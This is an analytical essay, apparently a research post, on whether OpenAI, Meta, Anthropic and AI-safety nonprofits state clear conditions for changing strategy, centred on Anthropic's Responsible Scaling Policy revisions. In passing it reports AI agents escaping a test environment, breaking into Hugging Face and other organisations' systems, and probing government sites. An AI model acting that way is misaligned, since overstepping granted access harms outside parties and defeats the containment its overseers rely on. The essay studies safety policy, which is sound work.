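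OpenAI has a possible safety argument for dropping the clause. In 2018 it mainly feared a hurried race, which combining two leading projects would slow. By 2026 Altman emphasized more the danger of a few companies controlling superintelligence, which a combined project would make worse. In November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Someone who fears concentration more than haste could reasonably think the clause had become harmful, but neither text connects this argument to the Charter.

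### An AGI trigger worth billions

The day after Altman published the principles, OpenAI and Microsoft ended a different promise that depended on AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The companies had great trouble deciding when that would be.

According to documents reported in 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Even with a dollar figure, someone would have to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so. Profit is also the wrong measure, since a company might make $100 billion from software that falls far short of human abilities.

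In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also added a 2030 limit to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, which would end sooner if the panel verified AGI before then, Fortune (2025) reported. The new terms of 27 April 2026 depend on dates alone. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, and OpenAI keeps paying it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

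With billions at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a profit figure and then a panel to decide when AGI had been reached, and finally dropped the trigger. The Charter also depends on the term "AGI" but has no panel or fallback date. However, the new Microsoft terms may have made one part of the Charter's promise easier to keep, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. An exclusive licence would probably have made it harder for OpenAI to share its technology with a rival.

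### When OpenAI would change its approach to deployment

In 2023 Altman stated a looser condition in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". His examples of harms were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race.

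This is close to a tripwire for a strategy, but the trigger is OpenAI's own assessment of the balance. *OpenAI's “Planning For AGI And Beyond”*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the statement to an oil company's promise to deal with climate change later. The essay warns that even if the company is sincere, its interests may lead it to wait for a final proof of the crisis that never comes. Altman could have answered this by naming evidence short of final proof, such as a certain number of serious attacks using OpenAI's models in one year.

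OpenAI later stopped expecting a sudden breakthrough and began to see AGI as the result of steady improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI also wanted to learn about safety from systems in use, which is a reason to keep releasing models. The gradual view also makes the 2023 condition harder to apply, because if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, there is no obvious point to stop.

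By 2026 OpenAI was willing to hold back individual models. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in May that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. OpenAI paused some training that summer, and on 28 September it halted the release of an advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns. The next day it announced always-on agents called Dots and an upgraded model, GPT-6.1 Sol (CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026). It launched its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*).

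Holding back a finished model gives up sales, so the September decision is fairly good evidence that safety sometimes outweighs revenue at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the 2023 condition works, because OpenAI changed its plans for one model and kept its plan of continuous deployment. A defender can say that the balance shifted only for that model, and a critic can't prove otherwise from anything Altman wrote in 2023.

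The condition also covered too little. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No malicious user had asked them to, and the attack began during an internal evaluation, so stopping model releases would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's November proposals cover development as well as release. OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each in a series of capability thresholds. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, it wants shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposals don't yet specify the thresholds, so they have the same gap as the 2023 statement.

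### Meta's open models

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for a different strategy in 2024. He said AI companies should release their models openly, because this would spread the benefits, keep power out of the hands of a few companies and make AI safer. Meta published the weights of its Llama models on this basis. On a podcast that year, he also said that open release might no longer be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025).

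A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a condition on releasing weights has to work the first time. Zuckerberg was clear enough that Meta would respond by keeping the weights private, but he didn't say how large a change would count as significant or which tests would reveal it, and Meta would decide whether the condition had been met.

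Zuckerberg gave both commercial and safety reasons from the beginning. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away a $10 billion AI model* reports that he would release such a model if it passed safety tests and benefited everyone involved. He said Meta had saved billions by sharing its hardware designs, because other companies adopted them and prices fell, and he hoped outsiders would make its models cheaper to run in the same way. Open release also helped Meta catch up with rivals that kept their models closed. According to Fortune (2024), it had mostly done so by the time of Llama 3 in 2024.

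In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious, writing in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that August.

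A closed model from Meta doesn't show that Zuckerberg's condition had been met. He had never promised to release every model, so Meta could keep one closed for any reason. A company's most capable model is also usually the most dangerous to give away and the most valuable to keep, so safety and profit are both reasons to keep it closed.

The timing somewhat supports the commercial explanation. If Meta had become cautious because its own models had made a dangerous leap, those models should have been among the best available in mid-2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, the host told Zuckerberg that Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on a popular leaderboard and seemed to trail comparable closed models from OpenAI and Google. But Zuckerberg's letter was about future systems, and a sensible company would decide how to handle those before building them.

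Meta could make its reasons easier to tell apart by publishing the test result that kept a model closed and the result that would have allowed its release. It could also say what it would do if a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model. After such a release, keeping its own weights private would do little for safety, so a company that had closed its model only for safety would have much less reason to keep it closed.

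## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a test case

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with a list of the effects it had hoped for in 2023 and which of them had come about. It also dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, which many outsiders regarded as the most important part of the policy.

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic named dangerous capabilities and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. If a model reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or hold back the release until they were. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to define them later.

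### Four hopes from 2023

Anthropic describes four ways in which it expected the policy to reduce risk.

| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped for | Verdict in 2026 | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal forcing function | Staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model | Worked | Better filters for dangerous content, and ASL-3 safeguards active since May 2025 |
| Race to the top | Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might then become standards or laws | Worked | Similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and new rules in California, New York and the EU |
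| Consensus about risk | A model crossing a threshold would help persuade companies and governments to act | Mostly failed | Models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them |
| Government coordination | Governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company | Has not happened | Slow action on safety, above all by the US federal government |

The evidence for the forcing function is good but narrow. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, believes that without the policy the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public requirement gave them a reason to cooperate. But he isn't sure jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort. He also suspects that a similar push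 to protect model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under the influence of a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was. Still, the episode shows that a company under pressure to meet its own standard can either improve its safeguards or change the standard.

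The race to the top is harder to credit to Anthropic alone, because METR was promoting the same idea to other developers. Williams and Freund, of the institute GovAI, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies now have similar frameworks. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and the new rules that Anthropic cites mostly require developers to publish one. Karnofsky concludes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, the parts of the policy that became law were ones that did not slow any company down.

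### The grey zone

Anthropic blames the failure of the third mechanism largely on what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Its models entered this zone for biological weapons when they began to pass most of the quick tests. They were also entering it for AI research. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of its thresholds, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

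A wide grey zone is a serious problem if the same threshold is meant both to trigger a pause in time and to persuade governments to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can no longer rule out a catastrophe once the evidence puts its chance at 2%, that governments will act only at 30%, and that models take three years to get from the first level to the second. A developer that pauses at 2% then waits three years for anyone to join it, while one that pauses at 30% has exposed everybody to a growing risk in the meantime. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for safety and late enough for a campaign to succeed.

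Anthropic added the safeguards despite the ambiguity. That was cautious, but it gave the company little to persuade the rest of the world with, since "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for asking rivals to spend money.

One critic replied that Anthropic had hardly tried to create a consensus. He thought the risks were only just becoming serious enough to worry about, so nobody should have expected agreement yet. He said Anthropic could now have announced that its old commitments were coming due and that no company had a reliable way to tell whether its models were dangerous. He doubted that anything less damaging to Anthropic would have persuaded people. If he is right, the third mechanism has not had a fair test. But this defence also makes the mechanism hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that a stronger warning would have worked.

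The fourth mechanism mattered because Anthropic could not have met its own higher standards alone. The research institute RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

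### What would have counted as failure

Anthropic's assessment doesn't mention any result, specified in advance, that would have shown the strategy was failing. It compares events with hopes that had no deadlines. So in 2026 Anthropic could decide for itself how much of the third and fourth mechanisms had to be missing before it changed its strategy, and what to change it to.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who defended the policy in 2023, came closer to stating a condition when he said that the policy's theory of change depended on regulation. He named an indicator, but no date and no kind of regulation. Even if he had added "by the end of 2025, some government must forbid developers to continue when their safeguards are inadequate", people would still have disagreed about whether the condition had been met. Karnofsky thinks that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious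 safeguards or a pause. A critic answered that under the EU's code of practice, developers may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Both have a point, because the code leaves that finding to the developer. The condition would also have needed to specify that someone other than the developer must decide.

It would also have needed an alternative strategy, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, offers one. He says people in AI safety had to choose between two plans around 2023. One was to ask governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. The other was to develop tests and conditional promises. He guesses about 60% of the field's talent and money moved into the second plan. He now believes governments were even less willing to adopt conditional rules than direct ones, and that the field therefore chose the inferior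 strategy.

Karnofsky interprets the same years differently. He agrees that political will to slow AI was much weaker than he had hoped, but he saw almost no interest in limiting training, and he thinks this should count even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Neither man can settle the disagreement from the record, because nobody ran a campaign for limits on computing power that had the support of 60% of the field.

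One step in the theory had a public test. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate was near zero, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The lack of a pause is not necessarily a failure by itself. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards in place when it needed them, and a rule that makes a company prepare in time never has to stop it. But the odds fell that low because Anthropic removed the rule.

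### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version omits that statement, and most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry.

The policy itself gives the reason, most recently in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If one developer pauses while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up the promise before it ever had to pause, so its concern about the effects of pausing is based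 on argument rather than experience.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic started from strict safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it starts from looser safeguards and will raise them if its competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. None of Anthropic's existing practices became weaker, and ASL-3 stays, but protection against theft by most state hackers is now only a recommendation.

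One promise to delay survives. Anthropic will hold back development and release as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, a year at double the pace would make it

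9 × 9 = 81

times as effective. That is a demanding threshold, and Anthropic judges both it and the lead over competitors. When several companies are close together, and each keeps its best models secret for a while, clear evidence of a lead will be rare.

Anthropic has replaced the threat of a pause with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it lists goals and grades its own progress towards them. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. If the main justification is that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

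Version 3.0, as first published, required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund therefore say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework". By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals, which were to launch some ambitious security projects and to write an internal report on how long it keeps data. But a company can launch a project whenever it likes, so meeting these goals is little evidence of whether the risk has fallen.

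Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. It clarified that it can pause whenever it chooses, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and redefined one of its thresholds for biological weapons. It did not restore the general promise to pause. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it did not say what would show that publishing roadmaps and reports was failing too. Karnofsky hopes that rivals will feel pressure to match the quality of Anthropic's reports, so Anthropic could easily specify how many rivals must do so and by what date. A panel of outside researchers could then compare the reports without knowing which company wrote them.

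### Karnofsky's case against binding promises

Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025 and does not regret it. He says the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Under the rules for the higher levels, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not yet crossed it, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call, but he didn't want to rely on that continuing.

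This is Karnofsky's most interesting argument. People set a threshold in advance so that they can't explain away the evidence later, but the more they would lose by crossing the threshold, the more reason they have to explain away evidence that they have reached it. The obvious remedy is outside review, which Karnofsky wants eventually. He didn't require it now because few organisations have the expertise, many qualified people have friends at Anthropic or hope for donations from its staff, and an unreasonable reviewer could do damage that Anthropic couldn't publicly answer. Those are real obstacles, but removing the consequences of reaching a threshold solves only half of the problem if the company still judges itself.

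He also thinks that an early pause by one company would achieve little. While the evidence is ambiguous, most people would see a company that paused as deluded or alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He argues that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, while a company that has dropped out has nothing to offer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took a similar view, saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

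Karnofsky wants goals that are ambitious but achievable instead of thresholds derived from what would make AI safe. He says that he runs five kilometres faster when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, and people worked hard for it. ASL-4 was so far out of reach that staff could only try things that were unlikely to work, or improve security a little at a time and hope. He thinks the old policy worked because it made a goal public and embarrassing to miss, and that the threat of a pause added little. He may be right, but Anthropic's one clear success came while the threat was still in force, and Karnofsky admits that nobody yet knows whether the roadmap will work as well without it.

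Rigid promises have other risks. People who think a requirement is unreasonable tend to meet its wording without serving its purpose, as Goodhart's law would suggest, and they may come to resent safety work in general. A company can also commit to something that turns out to be a poor use of its staff. Karnofsky concludes that good binding promises are harder to write than he thought in 2023.

He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has a private document describing when he would favour one. He may publish a version of it, but he won't turn it into a commitment, because whether he would favour a pause depends on politics and on what evidence people would find persuasive. He could still set a criterion for changing his mind by giving the trustees a dated copy and letting them say later whether the circumstances it describes had arisen.

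### The critics' case

Habryka objects that a promise doesn't bind anyone if its maker can revise it at will. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered sharply that it did, quoting Anthropic's statement that "we commit to pause the scaling" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Habryka replies that the policy left out the condition that turned out to matter most, whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the policy's thresholds for pausing and never claimed that they couldn't change.

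The critics also say that people relied on the promise. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast, and that he should hold them to it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter rules. If the policy persuaded talented people to join Anthropic, or persuaded others to leave it alone, the company had already benefited by the time the policy changed.

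Mowshowitz sees this as part of a pattern, because many people, himself included, had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic then did push it forward, and said it had never promised not to. He expects the second disappointment to make agreements harder to reach, both between companies and with governments, because each party will discount what the others say they will do. He also fears that the behaviour of less careful companies will become an excuse for almost anything. He now wants Anthropic to say what it is "intending" to do and to stop calling its plans commitments.

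Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without thresholds, the danger may rise so slowly that no single moment sets off an alarm. Regular Risk Reports address this problem only if someone compares each report with those from a year or two earlier, not just with the previous one.

Each side conceded a good deal. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company to stop for other reasons and campaign for a general pause. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the promise. Karnofsky accepts that the old policy seemed like a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, prefers the new policy but felt something like grief for the first one. He wrote that he and other staff showed poor judgment in making it sound so firm, though he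 thinks Hubinger's remark is a bad example of that.

Karnofsky disputes how much people relied on the policy. He had expected such a new kind of policy to change beyond recognition, and he was surprised by how few people could say exactly who promised them what. It is fair to ask for those details, and the critics' record has a similar gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the faintest credence in the policy and asked people to take into account how often his cynicism proves right. When a reader looked for a published prediction and found none, Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had made several in 2024, in front of a group that included Anthropic staff. Those predictions can inform the people who heard them, but everyone else has to rely on memories of a conversation, as they do with promises that employees made at parties.

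### What the escape clauses said

Karnofsky answers the charge of a broken promise by saying that he always described these policies as having exits. The wording of those exits changed a great deal over the years.

| Text | When the developer may go ahead without the safeguards |
|---|---|
| METR's design, September 2023 | Competitors pose an unacceptable risk, the developer has tried everything else, and it tells the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
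| Anthropic's first version, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
| Karnofsky's proposal, 2024 | A company outside the agreement is close to building more capable models |
| Anthropic's second version, October 2024 | A competitor has passed, or will soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
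| Anthropic's third version, February 2026 | In general whenever Anthropic judges that the benefits justify the risk, unless it has a clear lead |

The table supports Karnofsky's account of his own record, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was clear with him, but it supports Anthropic less. A reader of the first version could reasonably have expected the company to pause in anything short of an emergency. Even the second version required a competitor to move first, and required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. The third allows Anthropic to be the first to reach a threshold. Habryka says that if the promise had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so plainly.

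Anthropic could instead have kept the second version and later used its escape clause. Karnofsky thinks this would have been worse. He expects that nobody would have been alarmed, and that other developers would have learned that such promises lapse once they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund agree with him for another reason. They see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the clause, or drop it openly and offer something in return. The second would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the total risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third, though they began with a rather negative view of the change.

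But the third option does not remove the temptation. Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a risk that others have created. The main difference is that it must now publish the argument and have its board and trustees approve it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level. They also worry that rivals will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They add that a company that says only regulation can solve the problem should, by its own logic, campaign harder for it.

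### The pauses of July to September 2026

Karnofsky made one testable prediction. He did not believe that any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow its AI development because of a policy like this. Within months, two companies paused some of their work after their AI agents exceeded their limits and broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped letting outsiders run cybersecurity tests on its models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards,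 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

Karnofsky's prediction is only about significant pauses made because of a policy. Most of these pauses don't contradict it, since the companies were reacting to something that had gone wrong. The hardest case for him came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI stopped this work because of a threshold while still in the grey zone, on the ground that it could not show the risk to be low.

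The pause may not have been significant. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after it described its own pause. Karnofsky never said how long a significant pause would be. If he had written "three months without training any more capable model, while competitors continue", nothing that happened by the end of September would have counted against him, but if he had written "two weeks of any major training run", he would have been wrong by August, at least about the length.

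Mowshowitz created a similar problem for himself when he promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Several weeks without some training environments probably falls short of that, but a defender of Anthropic could argue that it qualifies.

Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic paused in the summer even though it had given up its general promise to pause, which suggests that a company can stop when its leaders see a good reason. Critics can answer that both companies mostly stopped after their agents had attacked somebody, whereas a tripwire was meant to make them stop before. The old policy probably would not have done better here, because neither version had a threshold for cyberattacks, the most visible danger of 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic had only been assessing whether to treat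 them as a dangerous capability, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 drops even that assessment.

The pauses are more direct evidence about Karnofsky's claim that a company slowing down alone would look deluded. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have been ridiculed much for pausing. However, everyone could see what had prompted them to pause, and Karnofsky was talking about a pause based on ambiguous tests. The incidents may have given companies and governments a shared reason for concern, as Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would.

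In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. Altman's answer is weak evidence against Karnofsky's view, and Zuckerberg's is weak evidence for it. An agreed limit on pace, with a date and a way to check it, would be much stronger evidence than either answer.

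One of Karnofsky's critics complained in February that Anthropic treated political will as something it couldn't influence. The critic wanted Amodei to say loudly that a pause was possible and desirable, because the people building AI are among those best placed to persuade the public. Seven months later Amodei partly met this request by asking for a slower pace, but he still rejected a pause. If the lack of political will was a good reason to drop the old promise, Anthropic should be able to say how much political will would be enough to restore it.

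## Why organisations rarely state such conditions

Anthropic published its hopes and its thresholds, so critics could argue about whether its strategy had failed. Other organisations publish less for critics to assess. None of the funders, institutes and developers that made conditional statements about their own strategy specified all five elements: an indicator, a threshold, a deadline, a judge and an action. But people noticed those organisations because of what they had promised, so they may not be typical. The current strategies of four others, with quite different outlooks, provide a rough check on whether they are.

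### Four strategies without a threshold

In 2025 the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus from a range of global problems to AGI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it set itself a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course again and said it was "planning to identify the kinds of signs" that the plan was going wrong. A year later it published a fuller strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026) but listed no such signs, writing only that its work would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

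PauseAI is a grassroots movement that campaigns for an international pause on advanced AI. Its fullest account of its strategy is a 2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They list five ways the movement could fail and an early sign of each. One such failure is "crowding out", in which PauseAI's strategy is inferior because it takes money and attention that would do more good elsewhere. They admit this is hard to observe and suggest proxies, such as whether PauseAI raises its money from the same pool as other valuable work.

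The funder Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It aims to keep growing as long as it finds opportunities worth funding. METR describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes.

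| Text | Indicator | Threshold | Deadline | Judge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | News about AI's path or its own impact | None | None, but it would revisit its priorities after 2025 | None | Re-evaluate the plan |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Its own view of which problem is most pressing | None | None | Its chief executive, for programmes | Change its priorities and activities |
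| PauseAI, 2026 | Proxies for crowding out | None | None | Itself and people it trusts | Scale back, hand over work or merge |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Supply of good opportunities | None | None | Its own staff, by implication | Stop growing |
| METR, mission statement | None | None | None | None | None |

No row in the table gives a threshold, but METR's row is weak evidence because its mission is a single sentence. The sample is also small. If a quarter of all organisations stated full conditions, a random sample of four would include none of them about a third of the time, and these four weren't chosen at random. The table would also miss private conditions, and 80,000 Hours may well have written its list of signs and kept it internal.

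A reader called untanglerfish showed that such a condition could at least be outlined, by drafting one for 80,000 Hours. Under the draft, the organisation would return to its broader focus if AI investment fell below some number of billions a year, or if models failed to reach some benchmark by 2030. The draft has an indicator, a deadline and an action, but it leaves the numbers blank and doesn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met. A staff member at 80,000 Hours told another reader that the organisation would assess its performance, any unexpected downsides, and whether events were matching its expectations.

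### Donors, recruits and lawyers

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations whose results are hard to measure survive by looking legitimate, and therefore avoid close inspection of what they achieve. If so, such an organisation can be expected to say least about its doubts when it needs money.

Two of the cases suggest instead that needing donors can make an organisation more open, because it has to answer their awkward questions. 80,000 Hours (2025) considered not publishing a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025 because it wasn't fundraising. PauseAI published its list of possible failures in an appeal for money, when it had about four months of funding left.

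The need for money may still affect what kind of answer donors get. da Rui and Fournes pair all five failures with safeguards and class them all as reversible, though they say an association with violence is reversible only if PauseAI acts fast. Such a list reassures donors, but they can't use it to decide when to stop giving, as they could with a real condition. Even without a fundraising drive, 80,000 Hours admitted that its short review was more positive than a longer one would have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

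Stating such conditions could also discourage recruits. Someone about to spend three years retraining for a job in AI safety won't like reading that her career adviser might lose interest in the subject in 2030, even though she is the person who most needs to know.

Legal caution probably explains some of the vague wording, but little of why organisations state no conditions at all. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, so a company lawyer will prefer "we may" to "we will". We would therefore expect companies to make vaguer statements than nonprofits, but Anthropic's capability thresholds and OpenAI's Charter clause, despite their gaps, are more specific than anything in the table.

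### One demand, many reasons

Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, argued in 1984 that vagueness can be useful. If an organisation states its goals loosely enough, people who disagree can each find their own goals in them and work together. He called this strategic ambiguity. It should be most common in organisations whose members have the most varied reasons for belonging.

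PauseAI makes a clear demand, but its supporters' reasons for backing it vary. Da Rui and Fournes write that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. In February 2026 PauseAI UK helped organise a march of about 300 people in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the existing harms of AI, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* thinks many in the movement are trying to unite all opponents of AI, from environmentalists to lobbyists for intellectual property.

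People who want a pause for very different reasons would struggle to agree on when to stop demanding one. If PauseAI promised to drop the demand once researchers learned to control superintelligence, a member who fears extinction might accept that, but one who has lost her job to a chatbot would not. In PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the halt lasts until people know how to build frontier AI safely "and under democratic control", which partly addresses both members' concerns. But this is a condition for ending a pause, and it doesn't cover the possibility that campaigning for one is a poor use of volunteers.

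Coefficient Giving doesn't have to keep a mass movement united, but its staff may disagree too. The judges of its 2023 essay contest, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe. People who disagree that much can agree to spend more on AI safety much more easily than they can agree on the probability at which to stop.

### The price of changing your mind

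Barry Staw, who ran the early experiments on escalation of commitment, also studied how people judge leaders who change course. In 1980 he and Jerry Ross had people read about an administrator dealing with a problem. Readers thought better of an administrator who stuck to one policy than of one who tried several, and they were most impressed when the policy did badly for a while and then succeeded. The psychologist Donald Campbell had described the result in 1969, when he wrote that officials who promise that a reform will work can't risk an honest test of it. He advised them to commit to solving the problem instead, and to say from the start that they would try something else if the first solution failed.

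If people punish inconsistency, an organisation that revises a stated condition should suffer more than one that never stated any. Anthropic's experience fits this, since critics accused it of going back on its word when it dropped its promise to pause. Critics can't accuse Coefficient Giving of the same thing, because it stated no such condition.

80,000 Hours fits less well, though its dates for AGI are hard to pin down. In one copy of its 2025 announcement it thought AGI was plausible by 2030, while in a copy dated April 2025 it wrote "within the next decade". Its 2026 strategy gives "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner, for AI that can do the most economically valuable thinking. According to a footnote, 80,000 Hours chose a conservative date to keep the document "evergreen", and readers shouldn't take it as the organisation's current view. This saves editing, but readers can't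 tell whether to check the forecast in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

Yet 80,000 Hours has largely followed Campbell's advice, since it is committed to the world's most pressing problems rather than to AI as such. It publicly changed direction in 2025, and even a reader who was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation found the new direction valuable. It could probably change again without much embarrassment.

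### Feedback that teaches little

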